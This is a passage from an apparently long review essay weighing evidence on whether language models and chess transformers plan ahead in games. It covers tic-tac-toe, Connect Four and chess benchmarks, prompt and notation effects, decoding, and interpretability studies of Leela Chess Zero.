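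The 29 models not specially trained to reason won 0.7% of their games on average. Most of the rest, 71.9%, ended because the model broke the rules of the exchange, for example by using up its attempts without making a valid move. Models that avoided this usually drew. GPT-4o won one game, lost two and drew 27 because it could not deliver checkmate within the 100-move limit. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting. But o3 at its low setting rated only about 758 against an engine of adjustable strength.

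GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is an older model and much weaker at almost everything else, yet Slatton had rated it more than 1,000 points higher. The two estimates come from different engines and rating scales, so the exact gap means little, but no reasonable adjustment would close it. A supporter of the data explanation can fairly reply that the notation differed. Chess records list moves from the start of the game, while Kolasani and colleagues gave their models a diagram of the board without any history. But this reply weakens the strong version of the data explanation. The position is the same in both formats, and a model whose skill depends on seeing it as a game record has learned to continue game records, which is less than learning to play from any position.

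Scarce game data also doesn't easily explain why reasoning models did better than the others, since their advantage probably doesn't come from having read more chess. On this test, their training in written reasoning mattered more than whatever chess the other models had learned.

### Rules without records

The data explanation would also be weaker if models could handle games they had seen no records of. Mishra and colleagues found some sign of this with their invented games, where o3-mini scored slightly higher on the two-grid game than on ordinary tic-tac-toe. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested a much wider range of games. In general game playing, a branch of AI research, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start and has to play by them. The rules are written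 in a formal logic language, and an exact interpreter can check every answer.

Four models received the written rules of 35 games, among them chess, checkers and Connect Four. They had to work out what a move does to the board, list all legal moves, and give the position after a sequence of moves, but they did not have to choose good moves. A player needs all three abilities to look ahead. An answer counted as correct only if the whole position or list was right.

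| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |

The two Gemini models and GPT-OSS gave the right Connect Four position after one move every time, so ignorance of the rules is evidently not why strong models lose that game. Chess was much harder, despite the mass of data on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed exactly the legal moves in only 15% of chess positions. Chess has more kinds of move and more exceptions, and in this test the complexity of the rules affected the scores more than how well known the game is.

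Świechowski and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on familiar words. They replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings or with ordinary words of unrelated meaning, much as Kambhampati and colleagues had done with Blocksworld. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for five-move sequences fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings and to 52.3% with unrelated words. GPT-OSS fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings. Gemini, the strongest model, could therefore mostly follow rules that looked like nothing in its training text, whereas GPT-OSS relied heavily on recognising the names.

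Even the best models sometimes filled in rules they expected. The written rules of a game called *farmers* omit the rule that a player who buys one commodity loses a previously held one of another type, but the models applied it anyway. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that the rule was missing. Past exposure had influenced how the model simulated the game, even though it could read the rules correctly.

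If a model can follow five moves of a game it knows only from its rules, a shortage of recorded games can't be the whole reason it plays that game badly, though following a given line is only part of search. The test doesn't show how much of this a model could do internally. The prompt asked for answers without explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS are reasoning models that can work through a problem before answering.

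### Tic-tac-toe with every position available

Scarce data is a less plausible explanation for failures at tic-tac-toe than at Connect Four. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, and a list of the unfinished ones with the best move in each would be about as long as a novel, which is tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a modern training set. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions. Because tic-tac-toe is so small, we can ask what happens when a model gets all the data it could need.

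Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, came close to doing this. They generated every reachable position with its minimax-optimal moves and used this data to train three small language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, but the models only repeated the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes some reasoning and a move, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program rewarded legal moves, the right format and the best move equally. The models trained on about 80% of the positions in one version of the experiment and 70% in another.

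The table shows how often each model chose a best move before and after training. One prompt described the board in words, row by row, and the other drew it in text characters (ASCII). During training, the models learned first to make legal moves and then to find the best ones.

| Model | In words, before | In words, after | ASCII, before | ASCII, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.0% | 75.6% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
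| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.4% | 42.1% | 1.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.0% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 22.6% |

These gains are smaller than they look, because random moves in tic-tac-toe are often optimal. With at least five free squares, the largest model chose an optimal move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves. With one or two free squares, it did so 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.0%. Both smaller models did worse than random even after training, partly because they still made illegal moves. In complete games, the largest model forfeited 121 of 160 before training and none after. It then drew all 16 games against one of the weaker commercial models but lost 84 games to stronger ones.

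In the second version of the experiment, Nagar and Tan kept whole families of rotated and mirrored boards out of the training set. The largest model chose a best move on 72.9% of the boards it had trained on and 71.9% of the boards from unseen families, so what it had learned carried over to new positions and was not simply stored answers.

But it carried over only partly when the same boards were presented differently. The largest model scored about 25 percentage points lower when the board was drawn in ASCII (elsewhere Nagar and Tan give the fall as 73% to 44%). The model was also inconsistent on rotated boards. A player who takes an edge in the corner trap when X holds squares 1 and 9 should also take an edge when X holds 3 and 7, since this is the same position turned by 90 degrees. The model's moves on such pairs matched only 56.7% of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, because a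 position can have several equally good moves. But even when each board had only one best move, so that the moves should always have matched, they matched in just 60.0% of pairs. For boards from unseen families the figures were slightly higher, at 57.7% and 62.7%.

Nagar and Tan then looked for tactical knowledge inside the network. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a fact from the network's activations, and scored each from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfect). Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.0 before the network was trained. A probe for the strategic situation, which sorts boards into categories such as "guaranteed win", "must block" and "draw", scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. A more flexible probe reached about 0.75 and also showed no gain from training. Nagar and Tan conclude from these results that forks are weakly represented,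 but the probe had no separate category for forks. Most positions with a fork available would fall under "guaranteed win".

So training greatly improved the moves without making the tactical situation any easier to read from the network. That is evidence against learned internal lookahead, but the probes read the network at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would miss any calculation that took place while it wrote.

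The written reasoning isn't much more encouraging. In one example that Nagar and Tan give, the model plans several steps ahead.

```
 O | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | O | X
```

In one example, it is O's turn and X threatens to win on both 6 and 7. The model wrote that playing on 6 would make X block and would force a win for O. Nagar and Tan call the move optimal, which is technically true, but O loses wherever it plays, so any legal move would have counted as optimal. In another example, X was about to complete the middle column, and the model wrote that the board was full and played elsewhere instead of blocking.

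The amount of data can hardly explain results like these, since the training set contained most of the game with perfect labels. Three other causes remain possible. The models were very small, and accuracy rose sharply from the 0.5-billion-parameter to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training was short, with three passes over the data. And the reward depended on the chosen move, so a model could earn it without calculating anything, by using any cue that happened to predict the answer. Nagar and Tan favor this last explanation, along with LeCun's point that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, though Garrido Merchán's hand-built network plays the game perfectly in one forward pass.

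The worry about the reward also applies to chess records. A PGN file records the move a grandmaster chose, but usually not the lines she considered and rejected. Training a model to predict the next move therefore doesn't directly train it to reproduce that calculation, however many games it trains on, although calculating might still be the best way to predict strong moves.

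## The case that prompts, board notation and decoding hide the ability

A model that has learned a game well can still lose it in a test. The tester has to write the board as text, word a request for a move, and turn the network's probabilities into a single answer. An error at any of these stages looks the same in the results as a failure to look ahead. People who blame the test therefore reject the third step of the critics' argument, that a model able to search would have played well. Researchers call the choice of prompt, format and settings elicitation, and call it poor when a better choice would have drawn out more ability.

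### How a board reaches the model

A person sees a tic-tac-toe board as a square and can spot three in a row at a glance, but a model receives it as a sequence of tokens. In a grid drawn with bars and dashes, horizontally adjacent squares are a couple of tokens apart, while vertically adjacent squares are separated by the rest of the row, a divider line and the start of the next row. Nothing in the sequence marks a column, so the network has to infer it from token positions. The spacing can also vary because tokenizers merge common strings, so a bar may share a token with the space beside it in one row and stand alone in another.

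Compact notation creates a different problem because it doesn't give each empty square its own token. In X2/1O1/2X, the notation for the corner trap, the "2" in the last row covers squares 7 and 8, so the model has to work out that square 7, where X makes the fork, is empty.

A list of moves doesn't show the board. In tic-tac-toe this hardly matters, because marks never move and a square is free if it isn't in the list. Connect Four is harder if the record lists only columns. In "4 4 5 4", for example, the last disc lands in the third row because two discs are already in column 4. To spot a diagonal, the model has to count the earlier mentions of every column involved. In chess, pieces also move and disappear. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* points out that a model given only the moves is in effect playing blindfolded.

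### Supplying the board or the legal moves

Showing the model the position often made results worse in chess. When Slatton reported that his board descriptions had failed, someone in the thread advised him to "stay close to a pure list of moves". In the discussion of the hidden-capabilities post, one player had GPT-3.5 keep track of the game in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, the standard one-line description of a chess position. It made its first illegal move on move 7 and many more from about move 13. This is probably because the web has far more game records than written-out positions. Models seem to do better with familiar notation than with notation a person would find clear, which may also be why Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model did worse on drawn boards than on verbal descriptions.

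Supplying the legal moves seems to help much more. In one comparison in *ChessBench* (2026), a public test of language models at chess, a list of legal moves raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. These figures come from a summary that Claude itself wrote, according to the accompanying blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). The summary presents the jump as decisive evidence that the model fails to track the board.

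There are two reasons to doubt that reading. Even with the list, when the model only had to copy an entry, 27% of its moves were illegal, so something other than board tracking was going wrong. The starting figure of 8% is also oddly low, since Claude Opus 4.6 found a legal move on 28% of the randomly filled boards that Pleiss and colleagues used, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. If some answers in the 8% condition were moves in the wrong format, the list would have helped partly by showing the correct format.

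In chess, a list of legal moves gives the model the results of some lookahead, because whoever compiles it has already checked whether each move would let the opponent capture the king. A tic-tac-toe list only names the empty squares. Neither list shows which moves are good, so a model that picks a bad move from the list has made an error of choice. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, models could ask for the legal moves at every turn, but many such errors remained, and only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

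### Reading the board and choosing the move

Somani (2024) tried to separate the two kinds of error in tic-tac-toe, after winning every game against GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The models had to label 100 random boards as a win for one side, a win for the other, a draw or an unfinished game. GPT-4o was right on 92% and Claude Opus on 53%, so misreading the board can't have been GPT-4o's main problem, though it might have been Claude Opus's.

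The test is rough. It included no drawn boards, as Somani acknowledges, and noticing a finished line is easier than noticing that X is one move from finishing one. A better test would ask the model about threats on the same boards where it then has to move. Świechowski and colleagues came closer to this with Connect Four, where the stronger models always gave the correct position after one move.

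*ChessBench* suggests that tracking the board and choosing moves are partly separate skills, and that fixing the notation would not improve the choice of moves. It rates playing strength separately from coherence, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. If losing track of the board were the main cause of weak play, the most coherent model should be among the strongest. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence, 0.915, but ranks fourth in strength, with a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating, 1149, but a coherence of only 0.810.

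### The hidden chess player in ChatGPT

The best evidence that a prompt can hide an ability comes from chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* starts from the popular videos in which ChatGPT makes absurd moves. It uses a prompt that circulated online and, at every turn, gives the model the full record of the game so far.

With this prompt, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT checkmated the weakest level of Stockfish, at about 850 Elo, on move 22. Against the next level, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. The author estimated its strength with this prompt at about 1000 Elo. In ordinary chat, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another.

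The post describes only six games, but the contrast is too large to attribute to luck. The network was the same in both conditions, so anyone who judged it by the conversations would have badly underestimated it. However, the author goes too far in concluding that ChatGPT had fully internalised the rules, because it lost track of something when it tried to capture its own queen.

### Dynomight's experiments

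In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight reported that almost every language model he tested lost badly to Stockfish at its easiest setting. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the old model that Slatton had rated at 1800. A natural first explanation was the difference in format. A completion model continues a text, so a tester can give it half a game record and read off the next move. A chat model receives messages and has to begin its reply after markers that never occur in the middle of a game record.

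Dynomight's second post tested this by trying to get good chess out of GPT-4o, a chat model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarised the steps:

- Adding three examples of a game record with a valid next move improved play greatly.
- Having the model repeat all the previous moves before it gave its own also helped a great deal.
- Dynomight also experimented a little with fine-tuning. Willison found the results less convincing than those from the prompts.

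With the best prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison gives no figures for the separate gains, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

Repeating the game could help in two ways. It puts the game record into the model's own reply, so that choosing a move is once again a matter of continuing a record. This would be elicitation in the strict sense. Repetition also gives the network many more forward passes over the game before it has to choose. That adds computation, so a critic could fairly say that the improved result no longer shows what a single pass can do.

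Small details of a prompt can have large effects too. Dynomight found that some open models played much worse when the prompt ended in "2. " with a trailing space than when it ended in "2." without one. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a trailing space produces a token sequence that is rare in training data.

But the chat format can't be the whole explanation. *Rauno's Shortform* reports, from Dynomight's first post, that the gap between base models (which have had no chat training) and chat models was much smaller in other families than in OpenAI's. Willison's explanation was that OpenAI had included chess data in GPT-4's pretraining. A prompt can only bring out chess that the model has learned, so the prompting explanation depends on the data explanation here.

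### What prompting brings out

Even when a prompt works, it may not make the model try to win. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct a game record that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The model continued the record with the most likely moves. If its opponent plays a joke opening, the most likely reply is often the same joke. In one game from the discussion of the hidden-capabilities post, White moved his king up the board, the model moved its own king out to meet it, and White gave checkmate on move 9. We can't infer much from this loss about the model's ability to look ahead, because nothing in its training rewarded it for winning.

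An experiment in the winter of 2023–24 tested whether fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model, to give strong moves in a certain format would avoid these problems by teaching it to use whatever ability it had. Some prompts gave the game as one block of moves and others as a conversation with one move per message. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo made illegal moves a little over 25% of the time with the worst prompt and about 5% with the best. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made them at most 0.25% of the time.

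After fine-tuning, the wording of the instructions made little difference, but models that received one move per message still made more illegal moves than those that received all the moves in one block. None of the fine-tuned chat models matched the completion model. So a poor result after fine-tuning doesn't show the limit of what a model can do, because the model might do better with a different layout.

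When a model makes an illegal move, the game software usually records it, adds a message such as "that column is already full", and asks again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured how this record affects eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On average, the record made the rejected move about four times more probable per token, mostly because the model tended to copy it from the text. The effect was clear in four of the eight models, and one model showed the opposite. The effect did not appear for moves that were legal but losing.

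Telling the models not to repeat the move had no effect. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again was worse, and describing the failure without writing out the move helped most. Blocking the exact move in software stopped the repeats, but the models then made other illegal moves. These models are far smaller than the ones critics usually cite. Still, in Kolasani and colleagues' tests, most games played by non-reasoning models ended because the model broke the rules of the exchange, and repeating an illegal move in this way would turn one mistake into a forfeited game.

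### One token at a time

Producing one token at a time does not rule out planning, though critics sometimes argue that it does. A chess engine also outputs one move at a time, after examining millions of positions. A language model is limited by the computation in the forward pass, which takes place before the token appears.

Decoding matters for another reason. The software turns the network's score $z_i$ for each token into a probability using the temperature $T$:

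$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the software draws from the network's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0 this becomes greedy decoding. Suppose that in the corner trap a model gives these probabilities at $T=1$:

| Square | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

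The model puts 60% on the four edges, which all draw. Greedy decoding takes square 3 and loses every time, because the 60% is split among the edges and square 3 is more probable than any one of them. Sampling plays an edge 60% of the time at $T=1$ and 51% of the time at $T=0.5$. If the model instead put 90% on square 2 and the rest on the corners, greedy decoding would always draw, while sampling at $T=1$ would lose one game in ten against a good opponent. Neither method is therefore a neutral way to test the model. Effects like this might be part of why GPT-4o's win rate depended so heavily on temperature in the tests by Carvalho and colleagues.

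Greedy decoding can also make a win rate look more precise than it is, because a hundred games against a deterministic opponent may all repeat the same moves.

### Small errors over a whole game

Game results also magnify small error rates. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction $e$ of its moves and the mistakes are independent, a game in which it moves $n$ times contains at least one mistake with probability

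$$1-(1-e)^n$$

The second player in a full game of tic-tac-toe moves four times. Connect Four can take 20 moves or more from each player.

| Mistakes per 100 moves | Chance of a mistake in 4 moves | Chance of a mistake in 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 4 | 15% | 56% |
| 8 | 28% | 81% |
| 12 | 40% | 92% |

A model that makes 8 mistakes per 100 moves, near the middle of the range that Rada and Lisý found for most of the smaller models, would make a mistake in more than a quarter of four-move games. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because they counted only positions where a mistake was possible, and a game may have fewer than four of those. A model could therefore choose correctly 92% of the time and still have a record that looks poor next to a child's. By the same calculation, GLM-5.2's 91 draws in 100 games against a perfect opponent correspond to a mistake on only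 about 2% of its moves.

LeCun makes the same calculation for errors that accumulate from token to token, but he uses it to argue against language models. Here it shows that a model can lose a game while using a mostly sound method that sometimes slips. But a program that searched all of tic-tac-toe would never slip. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and a model that always falls for the same trap will lose every game that reaches it. Testers can distinguish occasional slips from consistent errors by asking for a move in the same position many times, at a temperature above 0, and in rotated versions of that position.

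### Predicting the punishment for one's own blunder

Slatton observed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict how Stockfish would punish its blunders. In the corner trap, this would mean taking square 3 and then, when asked for X's move, correctly naming 7. The model's weights would contain everything needed to reject square 3, so it is unclear why the model would play it.

Avoiding a blunder and finding the reply to it are different tasks. Once the blunder is in the text, the network can read it as input, and finding the reply is an ordinary next-move problem. To avoid the blunder, the network would have to represent the candidate move before it is written, find the reply in the remaining layers, judge the result, and lower the candidate's score, all in one pass. The network found the reply on the second pass but had not used it on the first.

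A simple program could exploit this by prompting the model for the best reply to each of its top-ranked moves and discarding any move whose reply is damaging. Slatton suggested adding a little search of this kind but reported no test of it in his thread. The model would also need to recognise damaging replies, and there is reason to doubt that it could, because GPT-4 failed to check its own graph colourings correctly in work by Kambhampati and colleagues.

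The observation supports the critics on internal lookahead, because a pass that had calculated the reply and used it would not have chosen the blunder. It also counts against the wider claim that the model can't look ahead at all, since the model has the parts of a two-ply search but lacks a procedure to combine them. The strength of this evidence depends on the blunders. If most of them left a piece undefended, capturing it is an obvious reply, and predicting that takes little chess skill. A proper test would compare how often the model predicts Stockfish's replies after its blunders and after its sound moves.

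### Should a real ability survive a change of format?

Critics reasonably reply that a person who can look ahead in tic-tac-toe can do it on paper, on a phone or with bottle caps, after a moment's adjustment. If a model loses its skill when the same information is rearranged, they argue, it had learned to continue certain strings rather than to play the game.

Prince describes an experiment on ChessGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned chess from about 16 million game records. In those records, every check is marked with a plus sign. When researchers removed the sign from positions with a check, the chance that the model would choose an illegal move rose to nearly 40%, although the positions themselves had not changed. The network had evidently relied on the sign instead of working out the attack from the pieces. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* summarises research which found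 that language models also evaluate rotated or mirrored versions of the same position inconsistently. Mirroring a chess board left to right changes nothing but castling, so a player who calculates should evaluate both versions almost identically.

Changing the format tests how well a model reads the board as well as how well it looks ahead. If some layers work out the position and others use it to calculate moves, an unfamiliar notation can make the first group get the position wrong while the second still calculates correctly from it. Strong human players would also make more mistakes if they had to play from a line of letters and digits. So worse play after a format change is evidence against lookahead only if the tester has checked that the model still reads the board correctly.

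Some models now meet the critics' standard. The top models that Rada and Lisý tested played tic-tac-toe about as well when it was presented as a game of adding numbers or a story about a river, though they could reason in writing first. Models that answer in a single pass have a worse record. Their best results depend on familiar notation, and although the right prompt made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o play stronger chess, the improvement could come from stored patterns as easily as from lookahead. Anyone who claims that a test hides internal lookahead still needs evidence that the lookahead exists, and better moves under a better prompt aren't enough.

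## The case that chess networks learn to look ahead

The strongest evidence that a transformer can look ahead internally comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which doesn't process language. Since 2024, several groups have found traces of future moves inside it. They and their critics disagree about whether those traces amount to search and what they imply for language models.

### How Leela reads a board and learns

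The full engine combines the network with tree search, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. Its input is mainly twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands. The software turns the board so that the player to move always sits at the same edge, so the network doesn't have to learn to play Black and White separately. Each square's token is a vector of 768 numbers. The network doesn't have to work out from text which square is where, so it avoids the notation problems that language models face.

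After 15 layers, the network scores each move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The software removes illegal moves before turning the scores into probabilities. The scoring method suggested to Jenner and colleagues that if the network ends up storing its present move on that move's squares, it might store later moves on theirs.

The training data came from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with the search switched on. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the network suggests which moves to explore and estimates the outcome of each position that the search reaches, and the search returns most often to the moves that look best. If move *a* received *N*(*a*) visits, its share of all visits becomes the training target. Training then lowers

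$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p(a)$$

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to *a*. If the search spent 700 of 1,000 visits on a knight sacrifice, the network should give that sacrifice 70%. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting, without searching, where a search would end up. It could do that by computing some of the same future positions, or by storing which kinds of position favor which moves.

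### Finding positions that simple patterns don't solve

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded sequence of best moves for both sides. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. These moves are plies 1, 2 and 3.

A strong network could solve many puzzles just by recognising a familiar pattern. To exclude these, the group ran a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%, since a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent it. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, because otherwise ply 3 would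 have no single right answer. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

The filter makes lookahead more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the full network is almost 300 times larger than the weak one and could have solved the puzzles by learning more patterns. The filter also skews the sample towards sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

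### Disturbing one square at a time

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the group made a copy of the board with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose the change so that the full network no longer rated the winning move highly, while the weak network's move probabilities hardly changed. They then ran the full network on both boards and replaced the vector for one square at one layer in the original run with the corresponding vector from the altered run. If the winning move became less probable, the replaced vector must have held information that the network needed.

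They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Replacing the vector of the ply 3 landing square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average effect was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle. The important square changes with depth. In early layers it is the square where the two boards differ, in the middle layers the ply 3 landing square, and in late layers the ply 1 landing square, which the network uses to score the move.

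A network that evaluated the knight move only by its immediate effect would not depend especially on h4, so the result is evidence against that explanation. The result also rules out the possibility that the network represents the rook's move without using it, because disturbing that representation changed the network's choice.

### From a later move back to the present one

If information about ply 3 is stored on h4, something must carry it to g6, where the network scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested all 360 attention heads and found that one, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), mattered far more than the others. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the ply 3 landing square to the ply 1 landing square.

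They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This identifies a specific path from the later move to the present choice, which patching alone could not do. But the path is far from universal. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, and in the minority where plies 1 and 2 land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than zeroing the one.

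A third group of results concerns what happens after the later move. The network has 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers cut the connections leading out of the square where a piece lands at ply 3, but only in the heads for that type of piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square, did little. The drop therefore seems to come from hiding what the piece would attack from its new square, such as a rook on h4, rather than from disrupting the network in general.

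### Reading the later move off the network

Finally, the group trained a probe to find the landing square of ply 3. Leaving out a constant, it gives each square *y* the probability

$$P(t_3=y \mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\right)$$

where *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the landing squares of plies 1 and 3, *h* is a square's vector at a given layer, and *U* and *V* are small matrices that the probe learns. The form copies the calculation inside an attention head. After layer 12, the probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles that it had not trained on.

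A probe can sometimes learn a task by itself, using the network only as a copy of the input. But the same probe, trained as a control on a Leela network with random weights, reached only 15%, so the trained network contains the later move in an accessible form.

The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that the network solves and in which the replies are nearly forced. Erik Jenner, the lead author, writes in a post about the results that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often the network looks ahead.

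### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the analysis to longer puzzles and reports that the network processes information up to "seven moves ahead". He counts the present move as the first, so the seventh is the player's fourth move, six plies later. A probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh ply, though still better than on an untrained network. Disturbing the landing square of the fifth ply affected the network's choice in most of the puzzle types he studied.

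He also found that L12H12 carries information from both the third and fifth plies. It responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it comes early or late in the line. This is evidence against the network storing a separate rule for each tactic, because it reuses one mechanism at different distances. But the mechanism depends on the kind of position, since L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head matters more in other lines.

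The evidence that the network looks ahead to the opponent's moves is weaker. When the opponent's reply lands on a square that no other move in the line uses, disturbing the network's activations on that square has little direct effect on its choice of move, although Cruz's probes can still find the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much processing. They also point out that losing information about the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate the first move lower. But minimax requires comparing the opponent's replies, and no experiment has shown the network doing this.

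The network does compare the player's own alternatives. In Cruz's puzzles with two good lines, it gave each first move a probability of about one half, and disturbing only the third ply of one line was often enough to shift it towards the other. Some of this shift is automatic, because the probabilities sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other. But the effect shows that the later part of each line feeds into the score of its first move. The softmax then compares the scores, and the highest-scoring move wins. This is the top level of minimax, where a player chooses among candidate moves.

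Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation between candidate moves in a newer Leela network. They trained simpler substitutes for its attention and feed-forward steps, in which only a few units are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, have a readable meaning, such as "an opposing rook covers this square along the rank". For any candidate move, they listed the features that most affect its probability. The lists for the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when it clearly preferred one of them. Random lists would overlap by 0.17%.

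Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It fits a network that follows several lines at once, but it would also fit one that rates each move by simple rules without computing any future position, because Leela scores every move from that move's own two squares. The overlap figures are therefore weaker evidence of search than Cruz's experiment, which disturbed a specific later move.

### Correct lookahead, wrong move

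Lookahead inside the network doesn't always decide the move. The clearest examples are Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Of these puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. A program that searched the tree would never give up a mate it had found. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, so that step alone overturned it.

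They also tested whether the training target was to blame by running the search used in training on the same positions. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the target would have favored that move. The network's bias toward safe moves more likely comes from ordinary games, where it works well, and carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Each rating comes from a separate pass, run after the move is on the board. Slatton saw something similar when GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct blundered and then predicted the reply that punished the mistake. But Leela's first pass already contained the right line, so the network had looked ahead and failed afterwards. Detecting this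 required access to the network's layers.

Lin and colleagues examined a simpler miss, in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They attribute the low initial probability to features related to White's own defence. So a network of grandmaster strength can miss checkmate in one move, a failure that critics would readily cite against a language model.

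### Playing strong chess without search

Other work measures how well transformers play without a search algorithm. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which they describe as grandmaster level.

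The table compares it with other players in their own tournament. These ratings use a different scale from the one for games against humans.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
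| Stockfish as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain the puzzle scores, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But "without search" needs a qualification, because a program outside the network carries out the first ply of the search. The network rates one candidate move at a time. The program lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each (about 30 times in a typical position) and plays the highest-rated move, so the network has to judge only what follows each move. Leela's policy network runs without this outside step.

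Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to name the best move directly, without a list of legal moves. The training data excluded every position that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as a board with three white queens. The network found the whole solution to 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with these unfamiliar sets of pieces. It almost always made a legal move on both.

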